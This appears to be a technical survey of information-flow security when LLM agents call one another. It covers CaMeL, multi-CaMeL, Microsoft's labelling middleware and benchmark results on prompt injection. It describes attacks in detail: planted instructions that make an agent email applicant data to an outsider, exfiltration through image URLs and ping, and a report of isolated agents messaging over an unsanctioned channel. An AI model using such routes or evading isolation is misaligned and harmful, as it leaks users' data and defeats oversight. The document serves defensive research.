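Two agents that each enforce their own labels correctly can still form an insecure system when one calls the other. Researchers met this problem long before language models. Nobody can verify a large network all at once, and checking its parts separately helps only if the results carry over to the whole. A security property is *composable* if it holds for the whole system whenever it holds for each part.

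### Two secure systems that leak together

Daryl McCullough worked on the question in the 1980s, beginning with *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) reprints his theory and gives an example of two systems, A and B, that each send and receive secret messages. At some point A sends the public message `stop` to B. Each system then publicly reports whether it had handled an odd or an even number of secret messages before `stop`.

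Each system on its own satisfies *deducibility security*, which means that whatever an observer sees, every sequence of secret inputs remains possible. An odd total could come from one secret input, or from two secret inputs and one secret message that the system itself sent.

Now connect the two, so that each one's secret messages go to the other:

| Secret messages between A and B | Secret messages to A from outside | A announces | B announces |
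|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1 | even | odd |
| 4 | 0 | even | even |
| 4 | 1 | odd | even |

The announcements differ exactly when the number of outside messages is odd, so the public output now reveals something about the secret inputs. The messages A sent used to hide how many it had received, but B now counts those messages too.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, argued for a stronger property, *restrictiveness*. Say that two states of a system look alike if they differ only in secret information. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

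1. It accepts any input in any state.
2. From states that look alike, inputs with the same public part lead to states that look alike.
3. If it can produce an output in one state, then from any state that looks alike it can produce outputs with the same public part, and the resulting states look alike.

B violates the second condition. B's announcement changes if one secret input arrives just before `stop`, and B cannot send another message to hide the change because A decides when `stop` arrives.

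Restrictiveness composes because condition 3 guarantees for one agent's outputs what condition 2 requires of the other's inputs. Suppose A and B are connected, and A sends something to B in one of two runs being compared. By condition 3, A can send messages with the same public part in the other run. B then receives inputs with the same public part in both runs, so by condition 2 its states still look alike. The same argument applies when B sends to A.

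A process needs no inspection if it accepts only data that may flow to its own label and sends only data with that label or a higher one, because any such process is automatically restrictive. A language model can meet these conditions if the software around it fixes one label for everything the model reads and writes.

Weaker properties may compose under restrictions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a special method for connecting systems with feedback. A and B have feedback because messages pass in both directions. There is also feedback when an agent calls another agent and uses the reply in its next call.

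Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that the treatment of hanging programs also matters. *Progress-insensitive* noninterference lets secrets determine whether public output continues, but not what it contains. One of their examples reads a secret number and publishes 0 only if the number is even. It satisfies the condition because it publishes nothing when the number is odd.

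Suppose a second process runs beside the first and publishes 1 forever, under a fair scheduler, so neither process waits forever for its turn. A 0 eventually appears among the 1s if the secret is even, and the output is all 1s if it is odd. The combined system is never silent, so the secret now affects the content of its output, which violates the condition that each process satisfied alone.

The session types of Derakhshan, Balzer and Yao guarantee progress-sensitive noninterference. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that this property still holds when processes that satisfy it run in parallel, although it can fail if a process receives its own output back as input. LLMbda's guarantee does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes, so one cannot assume that it holds for two LLMbda agents running in parallel.

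### How a label gets lost between agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, James Peters-Gill and colleagues test composition for agents that use CaMeL. They study *hierarchical agent-as-tool systems*, in which the agents form a tree and the user talks only to the root. Each agent can call its own tools and its children. A child treats its parent's message as its user's request, and the parent receives the child's answer like any other tool result.

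They define control-flow integrity using a *control-flow plan*, a program fixed in advance that determines the next tool call from the results of earlier ones. An agent or a whole system has control-flow integrity if it only follows a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL provides this for a single agent.

Researchers built a system of three CaMeL agents without tool policies, all running GPT-5.2. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, and the notification agent could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

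| Step | Label of the applicant data | What the acting agent's planner has read |
|---|---|---|
| the database agent runs its query | untrusted | the orchestrator's question |
| the orchestrator's quarantined model summarizes the result | untrusted | the user's request |
| the orchestrator inserts the summary into a message to the notification agent | untrusted | the user's request |
| the notification agent receives the message as its user's request | **trusted** | the whole message, including the planted instruction |

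The notification agent's planner then wrote a plan with two steps, the Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. The other two agents' plans did not change.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure *boundary laundering*. In the terms used earlier, the call endorsed the summary, but no `endorse` statement appears in any agent's code for a reviewer to find. The label disappears because the interface between the agents accepts one piece of text and has no place for it, so better tracking inside each agent would not fix the failure.

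Using CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that have to take over the agent that first reads the data. In the OMNI-Leak attack, an attacker uses public data to trick a database agent into also reading a private database. The attack failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents. Five trials is a small sample, but one would expect this result because the database agent's planner never sees the data.

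### The impossibility claim

Peters-Gill and colleagues also make a general claim. If a hierarchical system has at least two agents and at least one tool with untrusted results, the system lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. The claim rests on an *expressivity assumption* about what users can ask for:

1. For every tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
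2. For every pair of tools an agent has, and any arguments for the first, some instruction makes the agent call the first tool with those arguments and then call the second with arguments that depend on the result.

Here "tools" includes child agents, and the two tools in a pair may be the same tool. The proof starts with an agent X that has a tool with untrusted results. Since the system has at least two agents, X has a child or a parent.

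- If X has a child, part 2 supplies an instruction that makes X call the tool and then send the child a message that depends on the result. The child's plan now depends on untrusted data.
- If X has a parent, part 1 supplies a question that makes X call the tool and return the result. Part 2 supplies an instruction that makes the parent ask X this question and then call X again with a message that depends on the answer. X's second plan now depends on untrusted data.

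In the case with a parent agent, nothing reaches a third agent. A planner with a single reader agent can fail by quoting the reader's first answer in a follow-up question.

The claim is weaker than it sounds because it follows almost directly from the assumption. Under Part 2, a user can get an agent to build one call from the result of another, and the definition forbids this whenever the result is untrusted and the second call goes to an agent. The proof therefore shows that some instruction breaks the property, but not that typical requests do. It also does not show that an attack succeeds, since a planner may read a planted instruction and ignore it.

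The claim implies that proving control-flow integrity for each agent separately does not prove it for the whole system, unless something prevents agents from turning untrusted results into instructions. Any repair has to make part 2 of the assumption false.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, gives every call to a child agent two arguments. In simplified form, the notification call changes like this:

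```
before:   notifier("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)

after:    notifier(message   = "Send the summary to Julie via Slack.",
                   variables = { "summary": summary })
```

The child's planner reads only `message`. Its plan can fetch the summary with a tool called `get_variable` and pass it on to Slack, but the planner never sees the text. The prompt tells parent agents to put tool results in `variables`, and the interpreter enforces two rules in case they do not:

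- `message` must not depend on the output of any tool.
- Values in `variables` keep their labels when they pass to the child.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The root agent's plan depends only on trusted information, and no message in it contains tool output. The plans of the root's children therefore also depend only on trusted information, and so on down the tree. Replacing each call with the plan of the agent it calls gives one plan for the whole system. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of this plan the system follows. The second rule lets each agent apply its tool policies to data from elsewhere in the tree.

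In a pi-calculus with labelled channels, `message` would be a channel with trusted contents, and each value in `variables` would carry its own label. Multi-CaMeL enforces the condition on contents but not the one on traffic, so it accepts a plan that calls the payer if an untrusted invoice is marked "overdue". A type checker that required the channel's traffic to be trusted would reject that plan.

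Multi-CaMeL is stricter than a typed channel in another respect, because it bars all tool output from `message`. A typed channel would let the planner include an account number from the company's own register in an instruction, since the register is trusted. Under multi-CaMeL's rule, nobody has to label the tools first, but a parent cannot base an instruction's wording on anything it has looked up.

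Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it also fails to track skipped assignments. The wording of a message can therefore depend on an untrusted condition without the interpreter tracking that dependence. The argument for control-flow integrity depends on the interpreter enforcing the first rule perfectly, which the current software does not do.

In *APPA*, an ordinary agent starts a temporary branch with a copy of its own context, and the branch reads the untrusted data. The branch can return only a value of limited shape. Label changes stay inside the branch, and the parent's state is unchanged. APPA therefore restricts the branch's output, whereas Multi-CaMeL restricts what goes into a child's instructions.

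### Attack tests

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark, MultiAgentDojo. They divided each task group's tools among two to four specialized agents and added an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, went to an email agent, a calendar agent and a drive agent. The change did not make the tasks noticeably harder. Without CaMeL, the five models they tested completed about 68% of tasks on average in both versions.

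The table gives the attack success rate for each model. Every figure comes from 949 combinations of a task and an attack, and no setting used tool policies.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
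| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent already stops almost all of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The percentages in the third column correspond to five successful attacks with GPT-4.1 and four with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or nine in 4,745 runs, compared with none for multi-CaMeL. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level for either model alone. The combined difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they share tasks and attacks.

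The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that all nine successful attacks used boundary laundering, which its first rule blocks. The low rate also doesn't show that boundary laundering is rare in practice, because AgentDojo's attacks target single agents, and an attacker who knew the layout could address the planted text to the second agent.

### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four other agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They left out 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that no agent could complete as written, for example because the data did not exist, which left 112. These are average utilities without attacks, calculated from their results for each model:

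| Benchmark | Models | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | all five | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% |
| AssetOpsBench | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| MultiAgentDojo | all five | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |
| MultiAgentDojo | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 63.4% | 59.3% |

On AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowers scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowers them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops are 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers describe the additional drop from multi-CaMeL as modest, which fits AssetOpsBench better than MultiAgentDojo, where it averages almost 9 points.

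The averages also hide large differences between models. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 fell from 64.3% with CaMeL in each agent to 48.2% with multi-CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rose from 20.5% to 26.8%. GPT-4.1's drop is about two and a half standard errors, so it may be real even though, as the researchers note, the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every model.

Most failures under both forms of CaMeL came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a database agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The parent agent then continued with the wrong data because its plan did not allow for the substitution.

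A benchmark can also count a task as complete when the agent has not done it. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user asks for feedback to be sent to Dora and Eve about their websites. With CaMeL in each agent, the orchestrator pasted Dora's page into its message to the Slack agent, and the injection planted on the page took effect. In the published multi-CaMeL run, the injection failed, but the planner had written praise for the "clean design" of Dora's site into its plan before any agent had opened the page. The two runs also used different injections, so they are not directly comparable.

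### Labels from an agent that may be compromised

Multi-CaMeL assumes that every agent runs the Multi-CaMeL interpreter, which attaches the labels and passes them on, but agents from different companies may not all run it. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling delegated permissions, points out that an untrusted agent can declare its own labels. The receiving agent then needs an independent reason to believe them.

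A digital signature on the message is not enough. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system in which a "validator" agent approves actions and an "executor" performs them on a database of emails. They replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. They then gave the attacker the signing key and tested two safeguards:

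| Safeguard | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| signed, single-use approval for one task | all |
| separate list of permitted actions | none |

The signature shows that the approval came from someone with the key, but not that the action is permitted. The authenticity types for security protocols have the same limit.

The zero in the table shows that the executor enforced its list correctly, not that such a list is easy to write. The researchers derived this list from the same labels they used to grade the results. A second list, written by hand without those labels, also stopped every unsafe action, but the same team wrote it. Such a list also distinguishes actions only by their type and the resources they use.

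### Beyond trees

In a tree, every agent has one parent, whose message counts as the instruction. If several parents can call the same agent, its designer has to decide whether it remembers earlier calls. An agent that remembers them might plan one parent's task after reading untrusted data from another parent's task. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest starting a fresh conversation for each parent, and think their approach could then extend to any layout without cycles.

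Agents are harder to secure when they exchange messages as equals, communicate through queues or shared memory, or call each other in cycles. There may be no root agent whose user supplies the trusted instruction, and data can move through shared memory without a call where an interpreter could check it. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a general principle that data must never become more trusted by crossing a boundary between agents, but they have no proof for these layouts. Choosing a layout involves a trade-off, because in simulations by Gregory and colleagues, label creep was lowest when every agent could contact every other.

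Proving guarantees stronger than control-flow integrity is also an open problem, even for trees of agents. In one published run on AssetOpsBench, the orchestrator's plan tests whether a child agent's answer begins with "SUB-AGENT ERROR:" and, if it does, calls the child again with a different question and no data. Anyone who can influence how the answer begins can therefore influence whether the second call happens. Control-flow integrity permits this because both branches were in the plan. The noninterference property in *The LLMbda Calculus* would forbid it if the call had effects that must stay trusted, but nobody has extended its theorem to a tree of agents.

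## What deployed agents do outside the typed model

The theorems cover a model that misbehaves inside a sound interpreter. The model may follow an instruction hidden in an invoice or write code that posts a password, but the interpreter checks each action, and the proofs do not depend on what the model does. The theorems do not apply if data can travel outside the interpreter by a route that carries no labels, or if the labels are wrong to begin with.

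Whether a theorem covers a deployed agent therefore depends on several assumptions. Most of the theorems and policies in the preceding sections require the first five. None of them requires the sixth, but people who rely on labels easily assume it too.

1. Every source of data has the right label.
2. Every tool that can do harm has a policy, and the policy is right.
3. Data moves only through channels that carry labels.
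4. The running code follows the rules that the proof is about.
5. The observer cannot measure time or count blocked calls.
6. Trusted data is true.

### Microsoft's middleware

In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework, a library for building agents, now included FIDES. The component is *middleware*, code that runs before and after every tool call. Microsoft marks it as experimental and so far offers it only in Python.

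Each piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or "user identity", which is for credentials and personal data). The middleware keeps a context label for each run. A tool's declaration can prevent it from running in an untrusted context and set an upper limit on the context's confidentiality.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An outsider submits a report with a hidden instruction for the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment.

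| Step | Context label, or label required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| read the bug report | public, untrusted | – |
| read the password file | private, untrusted | passes |
| post the contents as a comment | requires public | **blocked** |
| overwrite a file in the project | requires trusted | **blocked** |

The two blocks apply whether or not the model detects the attack. By default, the middleware also stores the report in a variable hidden from the main model, which can query a quarantined model about the report one question at a time.

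When a tool call breaks a policy, the middleware normally returns an error to the agent. Developers can instead have it ask a person, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block and can let the call through. Developers can also turn enforcement off and check the log to see which calls the middleware would have blocked.

The middleware takes its join rule, hidden variables and check before each call from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, but other parts of the research design are missing or weaker. According to its documentation, the middleware checks each call against the context label alone, without separate labels for the arguments. It also treats everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted, whatever its type. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later overview, lists constrained decoding as planned work.

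Microsoft calls the middleware deterministic, which describes the check: the same labels always lead to the same decision. This is a weaker claim than the paper's explicit secrecy, and neither the announcement nor the documentation includes a proof that the code satisfies explicit secrecy.

### Other systems that track labels

Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The same overview describes an option in GitHub's MCP server that labels tool results. It labels files and issues from public repositories "public, untrusted" and those from private repositories "private, trusted". The package behind these labels only defines them and leaves enforcement to a separate service, according to its page on pkg.go.dev (2026), so a client that ignores the labels gets no protection from them.

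GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, is one client that can use the labels if the user turns on an experimental setting. So far it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools, and not for other MCP servers. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none.

The gateway can use lists of permitted readers in place of levels, which also catches leaks that involve no attacker. Suppose Alex asks an agent to answer unread emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the readers

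```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}  =  {Alex}
```

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reply could go out without anyone's approval.

Archestra's *Secure Agent with Microsoft Foundry* describes a commercial proxy whose rules can depend on whether the context is trusted. In the company's demonstration, an agent on Microsoft Foundry copied private information into another repository even though a model-based guardrail against prompt injection was on. The proxy stopped the same attack. The vendor chose this single example, and the rule that stopped the attack probably limited where the agent could create issues, which ordinary access control can also do.

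### Unlabelled sources

Microsoft makes developers responsible for securing data flows in its framework, and developers supply the labels. They can label each item that a tool returns or declare one integrity label for all of the tool's output.

The launch post and Microsoft's documentation give different defaults for tools that developers forget to label. The launch post says that the output of an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, and asks readers whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and says that an unlabelled tool therefore "fails closed rather than open". That is true for integrity, but the default fails open for confidentiality, because an unlabelled tool that reads salary records produces data marked public, which the agent may post anywhere.

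The documentation also says that the output of an undeclared tool inherits the labels of its inputs. This suits a tool that summarizes text but would be wrong for one that fetches a web page, since a trusted address can lead to an untrusted page.

Even a label that someone set can be wrong. GitHub's server treats the contents of private repositories as trusted, but an employee might paste a customer's complaint into a private issue. An instruction hidden in that complaint would reach the agent with a trusted label.

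*APPA* leaves an unlabelled source outside the lattice, so it doesn't have to choose a default label. Its *partial label* consists of *K*, the join of the labels known so far, and *U*, the set of sources without a label. A *cast* is trusted code that works out the missing label λ when a check first needs it, for example by looking up who may read a document.

```
combine (K, U) with (K′, U′)     gives  (K ⊔ K′, U ∪ U′)
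resolve source u with cast c     changes K to K ⊔ λ and removes u from U ;
                                 requires  limit(c) ⊑ λ
```

Here `limit(c)` is the least restrictive label that the cast may assign. If a check needs a label that no cast can supply, it fails. Suppose the invoice planner uses a new tool that nobody has labelled to look up how late the company usually pays a supplier:

| Step | Known label, or label required | Sources without a label | Result |
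|---|---|---|---|
| receive the request | public, trusted | none | – |
| look up the payment history | public, trusted | the history | – |
| calculate the average delay | public, trusted | the history | – |
| email the average to the supplier | requires public | the cast finds that only staff may read the history, so the label rises to secret | **blocked** |

With Microsoft's default, the history would count as public, and the confidentiality check would let the email through.

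*APPA* proves that waiting to label a source does not weaken later checks, provided that each cast is sound. A cast is sound if the label it returns is at least as restrictive as the correct one, so that `label(u) ⊑ λ`. Let *s* be the most restrictive label that a tool accepts. If the check passes, then

```
K ⊔ label(u)   ⊑   K ⊔ λ   ⊑   s
```

and the check would also have passed if someone had labelled the source correctly in advance. The proof moves the burden from the tools to the casts. A cast that wrongly judges the payment history public lets the email go, unless its limit forbids that answer.

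A further theorem covers calls that fail their check. Such a call can proceed only if an authority, such as a manager or a fixed rule, approves that exact call, and the approval expires with that call. Injected text cannot forge an approval or widen what an authority may approve. The paper describes this as authorized and audited release, "not general noninterference for arbitrary agent systems".

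### Tools and their policies

The middleware's documentation is also unclear about whether a tool with no policy can run when the context is untrusted. It describes a list of tools that may, which suggests that other tools may not. Yet in the bug-report example, the file-reading tool is not on the list and still runs after the agent has read the malicious report. Developers who need to block a tool should do so explicitly.

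In its overview, Microsoft suggests deriving policies from annotations that MCP servers already supply. An agent could freely use a tool marked as read-only and confined to a closed system. It could pass only public arguments to a read-only tool that reaches the open internet, and it would always need a person's approval to use a tool marked as destructive. This would cover many tools with little effort, but only if whoever wrote the server annotated them correctly.

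A check made before a tool call can miss a leak when the call both reads and sends data. In one of *APPA*'s test tasks, a single call reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that checks only the context label beforehand allows the call, because the context isn't yet labeled confidential. *APPA* first joins the context label with the label that the tool declares for the data it will read, so the call fails the check. If the declaration is wrong, a second check on the result can still keep the data out of the model's context, but the email will already have been sent.

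*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why nobody can write all of an agent's policies in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task comes from its user in ordinary language and can change partway through. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" also leaves open what counts as sensitive. Existing systems that translate such rules into formal policies typically use a language model and do not verify its output.

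Verifying that an agent's policy follows a rule would mean showing that the two agree in every situation the agent can reach. No direct check can show this while the rule is ambiguous. Incomplete descriptions of the agent add to the problem, and Liu's survey found that configuration files often omit part of the program.

*APPA*'s comparison with Microsoft's middleware shows how much the policies matter. *APPA* tests three models on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, its own set of 20 office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with *APPA*. On Bench-Corp, 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against the middleware, depending on the model and settings.

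However, *APPA*'s developers also wrote the middleware's policies. Those policies had no rules about exact recipients, the required order of steps, or documents that the agent may release only once, all of which Bench-Corp tests. The corresponding author has an Archestra address, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison is good evidence that a system that tracks labels correctly still leaks information when its policy is incomplete, but it provides little evidence about which system is better when both have complete policies.

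### Channels that carry no labels

In the same tests, the middleware's policy left one path unchecked, from the agent's stored memory to its answers. With ordinary prompts, the agent completed all 150 memory tasks, compared with 71 for *APPA*. But when the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded. The unchecked path accounted for both the additional completed tasks and the successful attacks.

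*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and concludes that all eleven involved an insecure flow of information. Two of them show how easily a channel escapes notice:

- A document could plant an instruction in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text.
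- Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that contact the internet, but not before `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. To find that computer, `ping` has to look up its name, and the name itself could contain a stolen key.

A model of the first agent might include its messages and tool calls but leave out the addresses of images. Labels can cover this channel once someone has noticed it. Microsoft's overview suggests treating links to unapproved websites as public channels, so that text containing secrets is not allowed in them.

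Tool descriptions are another such channel, because the agent reads them before it makes any call. *PrISM* (Anderson, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, combined a label-tracking proxy for MCP with a language model that scans tool descriptions for malicious instructions. The worst-case success rate of injections on the InjecAgent benchmark fell from 67.75% to 0.13%, though the agent could do somewhat less on its own. The protection for tool descriptions still depends on the detector, which can miss an attack.

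In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages over an unsanctioned channel in July. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the incident. Labels don't track information sent through a channel outside the typed model, so the incident would not have invalidated a proof about the agents' approved tools.

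The paper argues that containment failures come from incomplete enforcement and do not show, as some critics conclude, that no surrounding system can contain a sufficiently capable model. Every request must be checked, including indirect requests through a service that several agents share. The paper also argues that explicit policies have advantages over a model's good behaviour. People can trace a decision to a rule and compare the rule with a specification. If the enforcement stays correct, removing a permission also never allows something that was previously forbidden.

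This is a good reason to enforce policies outside the model. It does not show whether the list of channels is complete, and a proof cannot show this either, because the proof takes the list as given. Designers can shorten the list by removing shared services and network access that the agent does not need.

### Code that departs from its rules

Even a simple join is easy to get wrong. An unofficial copy of a proposed change to GitHub's MCP server describes how to label a search that finds issues in several repositories. The text calls the result a join, but makes it public if *any* of the repositories is public:

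| Repositories in the results | Label by the lattice rule | Label in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| public only | public | public |
| private only | people who can read all of them | people who can read all of them |
| public and private | people who can read all the private ones | **public** |

With the label in the last row, an agent could post a private issue publicly if the same search also found a public one. This was a proposal, so it is not evidence of a flaw in the released server, but it does show that someone can know the right rule and still write down the wrong one. A later version of the label package, listed on pkg.go.dev, has a separate labelling function for each kind of result, and any of these functions could contain a similar mistake.

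The gaps in CaMeL's tracking were also differences between the rules and the code. LLMbda's verified interpreter removes most of these differences, but no such proof covers tools and outside services. This is a problem for rules about an agent's history. *APPA* logs completed actions so that a policy can require, for example, that the agent pay an invoice only once. If the payment goes through but the bank's confirmation gets lost, the log doesn't include the payment and the rule allows a second one. The remedy has to come from outside the label system. The bank can give each payment a unique number and ignore repeats, or the company can compare its log with its bank statement.

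### Delays and blocked calls

Most of the theorems allow a program to leak information by stopping, and a blocked tool call can leak information in the same way. Suppose the bug-report agent searches private files for a customer's name before it comments, and the search tool attaches a private label to each item it finds. If the search finds anything, a private label enters the context and the middleware blocks the comment. Otherwise, the comment appears. Anyone who files reports under different names and watches for comments could learn which names are in the files.

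This is the same leak as in Fenton's example, because the label rises in only one of the two cases. A tool can prevent it by labelling the whole result, even when the result is empty. MCP labels allow this, since a server can attach one label to an entire result as well as to its parts.

Asking a person for approval makes the comment late instead of missing. An outsider who sees some comments appear within seconds and others hours later can tell which calls needed approval. Like most type systems for threads, *APPA* excludes timing channels from its guarantees. A company could post all comments at fixed hours, which would hide short delays but slow down every reply.

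The middleware's log is another channel, because by default it records every call that the policy blocks or sends for approval. Denning's warning about logs of aborted operations applies to it, so the log needs its own label, at least as restrictive as the labels on the data that influenced the blocked calls.

### Messages without types

Agents that call other agents mostly exchange free text, which is hard to fit into a session type. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify three properties of language-model agents that break the usual assumptions of calculi such as the pi-calculus:

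- An agent's reply is a random sample, so the same message can lead to different answers.
- Messages have no formal type signature. The receiver can expect something close to the right form most of the time, but not always.
- The meaning of a message can drift over several rounds, even if no single step contains an obvious error.

They attribute many checking failures in another team's earlier study of more than 1,600 agent runs to the missing signatures. This is their interpretation of the data, and they did not measure it themselves.

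Existing systems partly address the first two problems. The LLMbda theorem compares probabilities, but only for one sequential program. Constrained decoding or a compiler can force a reply into a given type. Drift is harder to handle. Suppose the planner asks a clerk to "look over" an invoice, the clerk tells the payer that it has "checked" the invoice, and the payer takes this to mean the clerk approved the payment. A session type would accept this conversation because each message has the right type and arrives in the right order.

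Confidentiality and integrity labels work better with free text because they record where the text came from rather than what it means. If the invoice influenced the clerk's message, the message is untrusted regardless of how the payer interprets it. But if all three agents have read only trusted data, checking the labels will not reveal the misunderstanding.

### Trusted but wrong

A value with a trusted label can still be wrong, even if it is signed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known maintainer could justify a less restrictive label for documentation, but only if a separate policy allows it.

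Restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it true. *APPA* lets a temporary branch read an untrusted support request and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. An attacker who controls the branch's model can still report a critical fault as minor. If the company has decided to trust such answers, later checks accept the false severity as trusted data.

False data can also enter a system without an attacker. In the invoice example, the register of supplier accounts is trusted because only employees can change it. If an employee mistypes an account number, the planner reads a trusted value, the payer receives a trusted order, and the money goes to the wrong account although no agent has broken a rule. Catching the error takes a different kind of check, such as asking the bank whether the name on the account matches the supplier's.
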